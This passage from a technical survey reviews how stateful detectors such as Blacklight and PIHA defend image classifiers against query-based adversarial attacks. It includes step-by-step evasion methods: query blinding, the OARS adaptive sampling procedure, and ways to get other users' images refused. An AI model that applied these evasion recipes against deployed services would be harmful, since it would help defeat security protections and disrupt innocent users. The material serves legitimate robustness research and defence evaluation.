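When Blacklight raises a false alarm, the user gets no answer to that one query. At a false alarm rate of 0.37 percent, someone who uploads ten pictures a day would get a refusal about once a month.

Trying again does not help, however, because the second attempt has the same fingerprint as the first. Blacklight refuses it until the next reset, which may be a day or two away. Even a user whose picture was accepted can't send it again, for instance after losing the answer in a crash.

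For video, the harm depends on whether the refusals are scattered or come in long runs. An app that labels 25 frames a second can lose one frame in 57 (the 1.74 percent rate) without much trouble, because the frames on either side usually show the same thing. But with a fixed camera in an empty room, the detector could refuse nearly every frame until something moves.

A ban harms users much more. If every match led to a ban, a customer who sent pictures at Google Cloud Vision's limit of 1,800 a minute would lose an account about every 33 seconds at Chen and colleagues' false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

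Averaging over 50 neighbours protects people who send only a few similar pictures, such as three photographs of one dog. But a customer with a fixed camera would soon have 50 similar pictures stored, and the next one could get the account closed.

The delayed bans that Chen and colleagues suggested would also be hard for innocent customers to appeal, because someone whose account closes hundreds of queries after the match can't tell which picture caused it.

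Other responses could be more serious, such as reporting attacks to the authorities and conducting forensic investigations of the queries, both of which Lee and colleagues mention. When most alarms are false, most of the people under investigation would be innocent. Investigators would also need the pictures themselves, which can't be reconstructed from Blacklight's hash values, so the operator would have to store users' images after all.

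### What a shared store reveals about other users

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, tested how reliably a refusal from Blacklight reveals that another user has sent the same picture. They first sent Blacklight 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to represent other users' queries. Then, acting as the attacker, they sent those images and 1,000 others, guessing that each refused image had already been submitted, and every guess was correct.

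This method can't recover unknown images, but it can confirm a suspicion that someone has submitted a particular image, such as a medical scan or leaked photograph. A refusal doesn't identify the sender, although the image itself may.

A low false positive rate makes the attacker's test more reliable, because the attacker guesses wrong only when Blacklight matches a picture that nobody has sent, an error its designers tried to minimise. In real traffic, popular pictures and video frames would cause some wrong guesses that don't occur among 2,000 different CIFAR-10 images.

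Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues suggest that the operator could refuse a query only after a randomly chosen number of similar ones, so that each refusal reveals less. They did not test this, and it would let an attacker get more answers before the first refusal. Keeping a separate store for each account would remove the leak, but attackers could again avoid detection by spreading their queries across many accounts. Operators of model-extraction detectors such as PRADA, which currently keep accounts separate, would face the same choice if they moved to a shared store.

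### Getting other people's queries refused

The privacy test also causes false alarms for other users. Blacklight stores the attacker's query, so it will reject the same picture from the next person who sends it, even if only the attacker had sent it before. Someone could deliberately send particular pictures, such as a company's logo or a widely shared news photograph, to stop a service from processing them.

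An attacker who has a picture could block it by submitting it once after each reset. At Google Cloud Vision's 2019 price, blocking 10,000 pictures this way would cost $15 per reset. Blocking pictures the attacker doesn't have would be much harder. Even with a million ImageNet pictures in the store, few new ones matched by chance, so an attacker would need a very large number of queries to disrupt ordinary uploads.

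Lee and colleagues considered the related tactic of overwhelming a detector with similar queries that are not part of an attack. They simulated it with noisy copies, and Blacklight flagged 97 of the 100 sequences on CIFAR-10 and 76 on ImageNet. Such queries can therefore produce many false alarms for an operator to deal with. The experiment did not measure how many queries from other users Blacklight would refuse as a result.

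## Disguising queries, or sending fewer of them

An attacker who knows that a service compares queries can disguise each one so that it doesn't match the others, or send so few that there is little to compare. Chen and colleagues published the first disguises together with their 2019 detector. They called the method query blinding, after blind signatures, a cryptographic technique for getting a document signed without showing the signer its contents.

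Query blinding uses two functions. The blinding function b turns the image x that the attacker wants to ask about into one or more altered images, which the attacker sends instead. The revealing function r uses the answers to estimate what the classifier would have answered for x:

f(x) ≈ r(f(x′₀), …, f(x′ₙ)), where {x′₀, …, x′ₙ} = b(x)

In the simplest case, the attacker sends one altered version of x and takes its label as the label of x. This works only if the alteration doesn't change the label.

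### Altering the image

Chen and colleagues tried eight random alterations, the same ones they had used to train their similarity encoder, so the test favoured the defence.

They built the alterations into label-only NES, so the copies sent around each probe were altered images instead of near-identical ones. They also reduced the copies per probe from 50 to 2, so one gradient took 8 queries instead of 200. The table gives averages over the successful attacks, out of 100 attempts of up to 200,000 queries each. The last row is a trained disguise, described below.

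| Disguise | Average change in ℓ2 | Success rate | Queries | Matches, encoder | Matches, pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 2.32 | 0% | – | – | – |
| Uniform noise | 2.32 | 1% | 15,700 | 308 | 308 |
| Shift | 2.32 | 4% | 6,710 | 131 | 131 |
| Rotation | 2.32 | 7% | 10,200 | 198 | 199 |
| Crop and resize | 2.32 | 7% | 6,130 | 119 | 119 |
| Contrast | 2.32 | 23% | 11,200 | 219 | 219 |
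| Pixel scale | 2.32 | 27% | 12,600 | 246 | 246 |
| Brightness | 2.32 | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 263 |
| Contrast | 5.10 | 37% | 19,100 | 375 | 85 |
| Pixel scale | 5.10 | 42% | 25,700 | 504 | 88 |
| Brightness | 5.10 | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 60 |
| Auto-encoder | – | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 12 |

The brightness attack caused 264 matches, compared with 6,377 for unmodified NES, because it sent fewer copies per probe, not because the change in brightness disguised them. It still caused one match in every 51 queries, the highest rate the detector allows, as did every other simple alteration. Only the auto-encoder hid any queries from the encoder, which lowered the rate to one match in every 138 queries.

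### Why noise and rotation spoil the gradient

NES compares the classifier's outputs at probes only about 0.1 apart in ℓ2. The disguise moves each query more than twenty times as far, in a direction unrelated to the comparison. When the disguise is noise, it therefore mostly determines the label of each copy. Averaging many copies would cancel some of this error, but with two copies per probe the estimated probability can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

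The results with 50 copies per probe and a limit of five million queries fit this explanation. The success rate rose from 1 to 15 percent for uniform noise and from 7 to 50 percent for rotation. But the successful attacks then caused 8,895 matches with uniform noise and 5,784 with rotation, so the attacker gained accuracy through the repeated queries that the disguise should have hidden.

Rotations, shifts and crops also blur the pattern that the attacker wants to test. They move the picture by fractions of a pixel, and the software fills in each new pixel by averaging its neighbours. This averaging blurs a NES probe because the probe adds an independent random number to every pixel value. A brightness change adds the same amount everywhere and leaves the pattern intact, which probably explains why it did best.

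Disguises also made the Boundary Attack less effective. Brightness changes cut its success rate from 100 percent to 2 percent and raised the number of matches from 288 to 473. The attack sets its step length by counting successful steps. The brightness changes distorted that count, so the steps shrank to almost nothing before the image came within the perturbation budget.

### Training a network to disguise queries

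An auto-encoder is a neural network that normally learns to reproduce its input. Chen and colleagues instead trained one to produce very different versions of an image that the classifier would still label the same way. The network, written α, takes an image and a random number, and training minimises this loss:

loss = H(f′(α(x; r₁)), f′(x)) − c · min(‖α(x; r₁) − α(x; r₂)‖², d²)

The first term, the cross-entropy H, is small when the classifier f′ gives the disguised image and the original similar probabilities. The second term lowers the loss as the distance between two disguised versions of the same image grows. With c = 1 and d = 10, the values they used, a distance of 4 lowers the loss by 16 and a distance of 10 lowers it by 100. The reduction is capped at a distance of 10 because larger changes would start to affect the label. For f′, they trained a separate classifier on a tenth of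 the CIFAR-10 training images, so the attacker does not need the target's weights.

The loss rewards pixel distance, which explains why the auto-encoder caused only 12 matches against the pixel-based detector. It caused 97 against the similarity encoder. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do better by training a substitute encoder and rewarding distance between its encodings. The defender could respond by training the encoder and the auto-encoder against each other, but Chen and colleagues tested neither idea.

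The more randomly altered copies an attacker makes, the more likely two of them will also be nearly the same, just as two people in a modest-sized group often share a birthday. The attacker can compare each new copy with the earlier ones and draw another if it is too close.

A better method is to make many candidate copies first, then choose the largest set in which no two are close. Suppose copy B is close to both A and C, but A and C are far apart. An attacker who sends B first can send neither A nor C, but one who compares all three first can send both A and C. Finding the largest set is computationally hard, but Chen and colleagues found that simple approximations kept about twice as many copies as checking them one by one.

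Some disguises can't produce enough sufficiently different queries for an attack, however carefully the attacker chooses them. If copies of a CIFAR-10 image differ only in brightness, two of them must differ by about 0.09 to be 5.07 apart, which is the pixel-based detector's threshold. Only five copies with that spacing fit into the range of brightness changes in the lower part of the table. The detector averages distances over 50 neighbours, so more than five copies could escape detection, but an attack needs thousands.

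### Extrapolating from two distant queries

A classifier that returns probabilities gives the attacker a better revealing function. Chen and colleagues describe an attack that never sends anything close to x. The attacker picks a random direction v of length 1 and sends two points along it, x + d·v and x + (d + h)·v. If the probabilities there are y₀ and y₁, and the classifier's output changes along a nearly straight line, then

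f(x) ≈ y₀ + (d/h) · (y₀ − y₁)

For example, let d be 6 and h be 1. If the target class's probability is 0.68 at distance 6 and 0.66 at distance 7, the probability falls by 0.02 per unit of distance, so the estimate at x is 0.68 + 6 × 0.02 = 0.80.

The attacker uses a new random direction for each pair. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so queries from different pairs lie at least about 8.5 apart. Each query has one close neighbour, its partner, but the detector averages that distance with 49 large ones, so the average stays well above 5.07. Chen and colleagues report that score-based NES succeeded against their detector with this kind of attack, but they give no success rate.

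A detector that needs only one close neighbour for a match, such as Blacklight, would not necessarily catch this attack. By the earlier estimates, when changes are spread over the whole image, Blacklight stops matching at a distance of about 0.3, so two partners 1 apart should escape it as well. Li and colleagues did not test this attack.

Extrapolation magnifies errors. In the example, the formula multiplies y₀ by 7 and y₁ by −6, so if the service rounds probabilities to two decimal places, the estimate can be off by up to 0.065. If the output curves, the error grows roughly with the square of d. The attacker can reduce random errors by averaging over several directions, but this takes more queries. A service that returns only labels blocks the attack, because both points usually get the same label and there is no slope to extrapolate.

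### Blacklight against disguised queries

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on CIFAR-10 against attackers who know how it works. These attackers added noise to each query, or shifted, rotated or enlarged it by random amounts of up to 10 percent or 10 degrees. The table shows how often the disguised attacks succeeded when Blacklight did not refuse any queries. The noise columns give the standard deviation.

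| Attack | Noise 0.0001 | Noise 0.001 | Noise 0.01 | Shift | Rotation | Zoom | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 85% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| NES, label-only | 25% | 15% | 0% | 100% | 45% | 70% | 20% |
| Boundary Attack | 90% | 90% | 45% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| ECO | 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HSJA | 95% | 10% | 5% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% |

Blacklight flagged at least one query in every attack that succeeded, but Li and colleagues don't report what share of the disguised queries it flagged. They also ran only 20 attacks for each cell, so a 5 percent success rate means one attack succeeded.

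Blacklight does not match an image to a shifted copy, but it still detected shifted queries, probably because the shifts repeat. A shift of up to 10 percent moves a 32-pixel image by at most three whole pixels in each direction, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 possible positions. On average, some position recurs after about nine queries, and two queries in the same position match as if the attacker had not shifted them.

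Feng and colleagues applied a stricter test, which counted an attack as failed at the detector's first match. They disguised queries with a combination of shifts, rotations and zooming, and ran six attacks on three image datasets. Against Blacklight and PIHA, every attack except Square succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. Square succeeded in 14 to 33 percent of attempts against Blacklight, and in up to 35 percent against PIHA, after about two queries on average. Two queries are too few for a search, so the disguise probably helped Square's first guesses get past the detector without sustaining a longer attack. When Feng and colleagues inspected the failures, they found that the classifier's answers had become too imprecise to guide the search.

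An attacker can also take larger steps. This separates one gradient estimate from the next, but the probes for a single gradient stay close together unless the attacker enlarges the sampling radius too. Li and colleagues increased the learning rate of NES more than a thousandfold, until no attack succeeded, and Blacklight still detected every attack. For HSJA, they increased it up to a millionfold, and the attack's success rate fell to 15 percent.

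As described in the section on false alarms, allowing a more visible change to the picture helped the Boundary Attack and HSJA evade detection, probably because they could stop before the last small steps. NES and ECO were still detected even at four times the usual perturbation budget.

### Changing one value in every window

The most specialised disguise targets Blacklight's hashing by changing at least one pixel value in every window enough to move it to another level. In an early version of their paper, Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows every setting except the secret salts. On CIFAR-10, the accumulated changes exceeded the perturbation budget after 23 queries if the attacker avoided all shared hashes, and after 533 if the attacker allowed as many shared hashes as Blacklight tolerates.

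Only the finished adversarial example has to stay within the budget, so their argument that the attack was impractical is weak. For the published version, they ran such attacks, which they call guided transformations, up to the query limit. The table gives the range of success rates for the Boundary Attack, ECO and HSJA.

| Salt on pixel values | What the attacker knows | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
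|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Learns q and w by experiment | 0% | 5–10% | 15–25% | 5–20% |
| On | Neither the settings nor the salt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| On | q, w and p, but not the salt | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Blacklight runs without its salt, the attacker sends pairs of slightly different queries and notes whether Blacklight refuses the second. A binary search over the size of the difference reveals the width of a level (q) and then the length of a window (w). The attacker can then move values just across the boundaries between levels.

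Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with its salt on and its settings unknown to the attacker. The attacker changed 5, 10 or 15 of every 20 values within the perturbation budget, and Blacklight still flagged 78 percent of the queries.

An attacker who knows q can move each chosen value by the full 50 points, which always changes its level. Each query needs a new pattern of changes, or it will match an earlier one. Changing one value in each run of 20 gives 40 patterns (20 positions and two directions), and changing two gives 760 more. These queries escaped detection, but no attack produced an adversarial example within 100,000 queries at any perturbation budget.

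Even the smallest of these patterns moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.4 in ℓ2 distance, more than twenty times the distance between two NES probes. Li and colleagues argue that a disguise strong enough to prevent a match also makes the classifier's answers useless for finding the next query. Consistent with this, Hooda and colleagues found that noisier gradients increase the classifier's error by less.

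But the tests only cover particular disguises. The success rates are all multiples of 5 percent, which suggests 20 attacks per cell, and zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent. More importantly, most of these disguises change the queries in ways unrelated to the attack's search. In 2023, OARS avoided the supposed dilemma by spreading out the attack's own probes, whose positions the attacker can use to calculate the gradient.

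### Attacks with fewer queries

Li and colleagues also tested whether Blacklight would detect attacks much shorter than those available at the time. They kept only an evenly spaced sample of the queries from five existing attacks. With 50 queries left, Blacklight detected 89 percent of Boundary Attacks and all of the others. With 10 left, it detected 48 percent of Boundary Attacks and 31 percent of label-only NES attacks, but at least 91 percent of each of the other three.

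They then simulated an attacker who knows the exact gradient and sends one query per step. One standard method needed 6.3 queries on average, and Blacklight detected it every time. Another needed 3.1, and Blacklight detected it in 81 percent of cases. Neither simulation covers fast attacks like Square that do not follow a gradient.

A substitute model is a more practical way to save queries. Chen and colleagues tested a hybrid attack that trains a small substitute for the neighbourhood of one picture:

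1. The attacker adds strong noise to the picture, sends the noisy copies and records their labels. The noise must be at least 0.09 to keep the copies from matching, a value that Chen and colleagues gave the attacker for free.
2. The attacker makes more copies with noise of at most 0.01 and assumes, without sending them, that they have the original label.
3. The attacker trains a small network on both sets, computes an adversarial example on it, and sends that to the target.

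The hybrid attack used 8,192 queries and caused 82 matches per attempt, and it succeeded 14 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues note that it caused far fewer matches than most of their other attacks. But failed attempts use just as many queries, so each success takes about seven attempts and causes nearly 600 matches. That is twice as many as the plain Boundary Attack caused, even though the hybrid attack only had to produce the classifier's second choice of label, which is easier than producing a randomly chosen one.

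Blacklight's designers also tested it against hybrid attacks, in which the attacker computes an adversarial example on a substitute model and uses it as the starting point for a query-based search. On CIFAR-10, hybrid NES attacks averaged 1,473 queries, compared with 12,621 for the targeted NES attacks in the main test. Blacklight still flagged 99 percent of the queries, starting with the second or third, because a good starting point shortens the search without making the remaining queries less similar to each other.

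### Transfer without queries

If the starting point already fools the target, the attacker doesn't need to search. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) review more than a hundred transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They ran the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.063, using a standard network, ResNet-50, as the only substitute.

A basic attack that follows the substitute's gradient in ten steps fooled the substitute 99.6 percent of the time, but other undefended networks only 8 to 37 percent of the time. A stronger attack called GRA fooled those networks 46 to 85 percent of the time. In all of these attacks, any wrong label counts as a success.

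Attackers can also choose among many substitute models. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) paired 24 public models with 11 attack methods. The most successful of the 264 combinations made an undefended ImageNet classifier mislabel every picture. A stateful detector can't catch such attacks, so the classifier itself has to resist them.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Chen et al. and Li et al. both recommend ensemble adversarial training for this purpose. Ordinary adversarial training computes adversarial examples on the classifier as it trains and teaches it to label them correctly. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin et al. (2017) found that when each example is computed in a single step, which is faster, the classifier can do well in training by developing a misleading gradient that produces weak examples. One network trained this way mislabelled 27 percent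 of the examples computed on itself, but 36 percent of those computed on an undefended network.

Their remedy is to take some of the adversarial examples from other networks that are already trained. The classifier's own gradient doesn't affect these examples, so the classifier has to learn to resist them. In each batch, the trainer replaces half the pictures with adversarial examples from either the classifier or one of the other networks, chosen at random.

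The table gives error rates on ImageNet with a budget of 0.063. The last column is the highest error rate over a series of attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

| Network | Training | Unaltered pictures | Transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Standard | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Adversarial, single-step | 22.0% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble adversarial | 23.6% | 34.0% |
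| Inception ResNet v2 | Standard | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Adversarial, single-step | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 27.0% |

The method reduced accuracy only slightly here, but much more when Chen and colleagues used it on CIFAR-10, where the error rate on unaltered pictures rose from 7.8 to 14.6 percent. But the success rate of the best transfer attack they had tried fell from 74 to 14 percent, no higher than that error rate. Their detector worked as before on the new classifier, and the hybrid attack's success rate dropped from 14 to 5 percent.

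Tramèr and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee, but it covers future attacks only if they are not "much stronger" on average than those used in training. Transfer attacks have improved a lot since then. The most effective ones in Tramèr and colleagues' tests took a single step. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the single-step method fooled one undefended network 55 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for GRA. Li and colleagues' successful test of Blacklight with adversarial training has the same weakness, because it used an early transfer attack.

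Researchers now use the 2017 networks mainly as targets for new attacks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), for instance, includes three of them among its six "defense models". But the idea behind them is still in use. PubDef trains a classifier on examples transferred from three or four public models, chosen because they were trained in different ways. Sitawarin and colleagues compared it with the best available networks of the same design trained with ordinary adversarial training. The table gives accuracy, and the attacked columns give accuracy under the most successful of the 264 transfer attacks.

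| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

Ordinary adversarial training reduces accuracy by 11 to 18 percentage points, which Sitawarin and colleagues consider unacceptable for most services. PubDef avoids most of that loss by defending against fewer kinds of attack. It relies on other defences, such as query monitoring, to stop query-based attacks, and an attacker who trains a private substitute model may get past PubDef.

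That reliance is a problem when attacks are short. On CIFAR-10, the Square attack reduced the accuracy of a PubDef classifier to 55 percent within 100 queries and to 9 percent within 1,000. The best adversarially trained network still had 78 percent accuracy after 100 queries and 67 percent after 1,000. A detector that protects a PubDef classifier therefore has to stop Square within its first few dozen queries, but Chen and colleagues' detector doesn't check the first 50 queries on each account.

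## Learning the detector's threshold from its refusals

When Blacklight refuses a query, the attacker learns that the query was too similar to an earlier one. An answer means that the query was far enough from every stored query. An attacker who doesn't know how the detector measures similarity can therefore still find the smallest distance that avoids a match, by sending images at various distances from each other.

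OARS (Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling) is built on this idea. In computer science, an oracle is something that answers one kind of question on request. Here the detector is the oracle, and its refusals reveal whether two inputs count as similar. OARS appeared in the final version of a paper. The first version, from March 2023, had a different title and began with a simpler finding.

### Changing one setting of an existing attack

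In *Investigating Stateful Defenses Against Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) ran the NES attack against Blacklight at its recommended settings and changed only σ, the size of the random patterns that NES adds to the current image. Blacklight's designers had tested the attack with the usual σ of 0.001.

Each gradient estimate used 64 random patterns, each step changed every pixel value by 0.01, and the attacker could take 200 steps, or about 13,000 queries. An attack succeeded if it produced any wrong label with an ℓ∞ change of at most 0.05. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under attack on 500 CIFAR-10 and 100 ImageNet images. The shares of refused queries are averages over the successful attacks. The window columns apply the earlier estimate of Blacklight's rounding to two probes of the same image.

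| σ | CIFAR-10: windows that differ | CIFAR-10: queries refused | CIFAR-10: accuracy | ImageNet: windows that differ | ImageNet: queries refused | ImageNet: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 91.7% | – | – | 78.3% |
| 0.001 | 13% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 29% | 95.6% | 73.0% |
| 0.005 | 50% | 89.4% | 70.4% | 82% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| 0.01 | 75% | 2.4% | 6.4% | 97% | 0.8% | 28.0% |
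| 0.05 | Almost 100% | 0.6% | 6.8% | Almost 100% | 0.9% | 50.0% |

Raising σ from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under attack from 82.2 to 6.4 percent. At the higher setting, the attack succeeded on 93 percent of the images that the classifier normally labels correctly, and successful attacks took only about 300 queries.

By these estimates, ImageNet needs less noise because Blacklight's windows are longer there (50 values instead of 20), so the same noise changes more of them. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.005 leaves half the windows unchanged. Any two probes then match less than half the time, but Blacklight compares each new probe with all the earlier ones, so it still refuses most of them. Too much noise also weakens the attack. At σ = 0.05, almost no ImageNet queries matched, but the gradient estimates were worse and the attack failed on half the images.

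Blacklight's designers tested attacks that had to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label, so the zero success rate they reported is not directly comparable to the 93 percent here. Even with σ at 0.001, the easier goal let the attack succeed on about a tenth of the images.

The same change did not hide queries from Chen and colleagues' encoder, which matched 1.6 to 1.7 percent of them at all three noise levels tested, close to its maximum of one in 51. Accuracy still fell to between 5.6 and 15.6 percent, because the successful attacks needed only 200 to 1,200 queries. At one banned account per match, each of these attacks would lose roughly 3 to 20 accounts, whereas the detector's designers had counted hundreds or thousands of matches for label-only NES.

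### Why this noise works and a disguise does not

The Blacklight paper had also tested noise of 0.01, adding it to the queries of an ordinary NES attack to disguise them, and none of the attacks succeeded. The same amount of noise can make an attack fail or succeed, depending on whether the attacker uses the noise in the calculation.

NES measures how the probability of the wrong label changes along a random pattern u. Over short distances the change is nearly proportional to the distance, so the probabilities at the two probes x + σu and x − σu differ by about 2σ times the slope along u, or 0.002 times the slope when σ is 0.001. A disguise adds a separate random pattern of size 0.01 to each probe. Together, the two disguises change the difference by a random amount of about 0.014 times a typical slope, seven times the difference due to u. The attacker attributes the whole difference to u,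 and needs about 50 times as many queries to average out the error.

If the attacker drops the disguise and raises σ to 0.01, the probes are about as far apart as the disguised ones, but they differ only by a pattern that the attacker knows. The signal is also ten times larger, which helps if the service rounds its probabilities.

Query blinding is also "aimless", as Li and colleagues put it in *Query Provenance Analysis*. The attacker chooses the range of rotations or shifts in advance and doesn't adjust it when the detector refuses a query. The disguise may therefore be too weak to prevent a match, or so strong that it damages the answers more than necessary.

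In their tests, attacks disguised with random rotations, shifts and zooming succeeded 8 percent of the time on average against both Blacklight and PIHA, but a few did much better. On celebrity portraits, the disguised Boundary Attack succeeded 96 percent of the time against Blacklight and 54 percent against PIHA, and disguised NES succeeded 40 percent of the time against Blacklight and 47 percent against PIHA. On ImageNet, the disguised Boundary Attack succeeded 27 percent of the time against Blacklight and 18 percent against PIHA. The disguise may have contributed little to the Boundary Attack's success against Blacklight, because even without it, Blacklight flagged only 1 percent of the attack's queries on the portraits and 3 percent on ImageNet.

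The two approaches can be combined. Feng and colleagues note that an attacker could use the detector's refusals to tune the angle of a rotation, in the same way as the amount of noise.

### Adapting the distribution, then redrawing

A σ of 0.01 happens to suit Blacklight on CIFAR-10. An attacker who faces an unknown detector has to find a suitable value, and OARS does this in two stages:

1. **Adapt.** The attacker treats the attack's queries as random draws from a distribution with an adjustable spread, called the proposal distribution. A binary search finds the smallest spread at which the share of refused queries falls to a chosen target.
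2. **Resample.** The attacker draws the attack's queries from this distribution. If the detector refuses one, the attacker replaces it with a new draw.

Statisticians use rejection sampling to draw samples from a region whose shape is hard to describe. They sample from a larger region and discard whatever falls outside the one they want. In OARS, the wanted region is the set of images the detector accepts, and the detector discards the rest.

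The search and the redraws each make up for a weakness of the other. Without redraws, the attacker would have to spread the queries far enough apart to avoid every refusal, which would make the gradient estimate less accurate. An attacker who skipped the search and started from σ = 0.001 would have nearly every redraw refused as well.

### One gradient step of NES

The March version gives the full search for NESRadial, a forerunner of the NES version of OARS. The search looks for σ between 0.001 and 0.5 in ten rounds of 20 queries each. If the detector refuses at least 10 percent of a round's queries (two of the 20), the search treats σ as too small.

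Suppose that the detector refuses too many probes below σ = 0.01 and few above it, which is roughly what the estimates predict for Blacklight on CIFAR-10. One step then goes as follows:

1. The first round tests the midpoint, 0.2505. The detector accepts the queries, so the attacker tries 0.126, 0.063, 0.032 and 0.017, which also pass. The sixth value, 0.0088, is too small. The last four rounds test 0.0127, 0.0107, 0.0098 (too small) and 0.0103. The attacker keeps 0.0103, after 200 queries.
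2. The attacker sends 32 pairs of probes, x + 0.0103u and x − 0.0103u, with a new pattern u for each pair.
3. If the detector refuses 5 percent of the probes, about one pair in ten is incomplete. The attacker replaces each incomplete pair with one based on a new pattern, so 32 complete pairs take about 71 queries.
4. Suppose that the wrong label has a probability of 0.034 at the first probe of a pair and 0.030 at the second. The pair then adds 0.004 / (0.0103 × 64) = 0.0061 times its pattern to the gradient estimate. With σ at 0.001, the difference would have been about 0.0004, and a service that rounds to three decimal places would probably have reported no difference at all.
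5. The attacker changes every pixel value by 0.01 in the direction of the estimated gradient, keeps the total change within the budget, and sends the new image.

The step takes about 272 queries, three quarters of them for the search. The published procedure repeats the search before every gradient estimate. It counts only the refusals, although the attacker could also use the answers to estimate the gradient.

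Twenty queries are a small sample. If the true refusal rate is 5 percent, a round has a 26 percent chance of at least two refusals, which would make the attacker use more noise than necessary. If the true rate is 20 percent, a round passes 7 percent of the time, and σ ends up too small. Redrawing the refused probes makes the second error less harmful.

The final version of the paper also uses ten rounds of 20 queries for NES, but with ranges and targets chosen for each dataset. On ImageNet, the search covers σ from 0.01 to 0.5, aims for at most 5 percent refusals, and allows five tries per probe. On CIFAR-10, the range starts at 0.05. If σ is on the same scale as in March, even this lowest value is enough to evade Blacklight, so the search for σ contributes little to the high success rate on CIFAR-10.

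### Longer steps and coarser boundary searches

Parts of an attack other than gradient estimation can also produce matches. The image after a step can match the image before it, and a search for the decision boundary ends with nearly identical queries. OARS has to change these parts as well.

The March version doubles the step size after several refusals in a row and halves it after several steps without a refusal. The printed pseudocode reverses these two rules by mistake. The final version searches for the step size in rounds, as it does for the noise.

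A binary search for the boundary halves the distance between queries each time. Suppose it starts from two images 8 apart in ℓ2 and the detector matches images less than 0.3 apart, roughly Blacklight's limit on CIFAR-10 when the change covers the whole image. The first four queries lie 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 from the nearest earlier point. The fifth would lie 0.25 away, and the detector would refuse it. After four queries the attacker knows where the boundary is to within 0.5, and can stop there and continue from the last misclassified point. The boundary point is less exact than in ordinary HSJA, but the attacker doesn't waste queries on distances the detector refuses.

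The Boundary Attack needs only small changes because it already lengthens its sideways step when too many proposals keep the wrong label. Feng and colleagues made it count a refused proposal as one that kept the wrong label, so refusals also lead to longer steps. If the detector refuses the steps towards the original, the attacker skips them for that round and continues from the best sideways proposal.

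For Square and SurFree, which don't estimate a gradient, OARS adjusts the size of their random changes and redraws those that the detector refuses. For Square on images, it redraws up to 300 times in a row. In *AdvQDet*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) left out ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient by finite differences, because they found it incompatible with OARS.

### Success against the four detectors

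Feng and colleagues applied OARS to six attacks. Without it, none of the six had succeeded against Blacklight, and only NES and Square had succeeded against PIHA, in at most 39 percent of attempts. The table gives the success rates with OARS on 100 images per attack and dataset.

| Attack with OARS | CIFAR-10, Blacklight | CIFAR-10, PIHA | ImageNet, Blacklight | ImageNet, PIHA | CelebA-HQ, Blacklight | CelebA-HQ, PIHA |
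|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 83% | 100% | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Square | 93% | 99% | 84% | 87% | 96% | 100% |
| HSJA | 82% | 76% | 50% | 91% | 77% | 90% |
| QEBA | 98% | 95% | 50% | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| SurFree | 81% | 67% | 93% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Boundary Attack | 98% | 90% | 38% | 46% | 73% | 70% |

For every dataset and detector, at least one attack succeeded in 99 percent of attempts or more. An attacker can choose the best attack, so these maximum rates matter more for security than the averages. The Boundary Attack on ImageNet had the lowest rates, 38 and 46 percent. A larger test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images gave similar results against Blacklight, from 83 percent for SurFree to 99 percent for the Boundary Attack.

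OARS wasn't needed against Chen and colleagues' detector, because unmodified attacks had already beaten it with 2 to 21 accounts. OARS also raised success rates against the fourth detector, IIoT-SDA, which protects malware classifiers.

Wang and colleagues later ran the attack themselves and found success rates against Blacklight of 92 to 100 percent on CIFAR-10 and 37 to 93 percent on ImageNet. Against PIHA, the rates were 61 to 100 percent on CIFAR-10 and 39 to 100 percent on ImageNet. The two teams' results for individual attacks differed a lot. For example, HSJA succeeded against Blacklight on 50 percent of ImageNet pictures in the original test and on 93 percent in the later one.

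Li and colleagues added tests on the MNIST handwritten digits, where success against Blacklight ranged from 2 percent for NES to 87 percent for QEBA. NES succeeded on only 40 percent of the digits even without a detector. In a small 2026 test, which a later section discusses, Lee and colleagues found much lower success rates against Blacklight, including zero on CIFAR-10.

Wang and colleagues also tried OARS on a modified version of Chen and colleagues' detector that compared each query with those of all users. On CIFAR-10, four of the six attacks succeeded every time, while NES succeeded in 53 percent of attempts and SurFree in 65 percent. The detector typically reported its first match at query 51, the earliest possible point, so these attacks did not succeed by avoiding detection.

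### The cost in queries and refusals

The next table compares the average number of queries on CIFAR-10 with and without OARS. The figures for unmodified attacks come from Feng and colleagues' test of Chen and colleagues' detector, which answers nearly every query if the attacker keeps opening accounts. They exclude the about 50 queries used to check for a detector.

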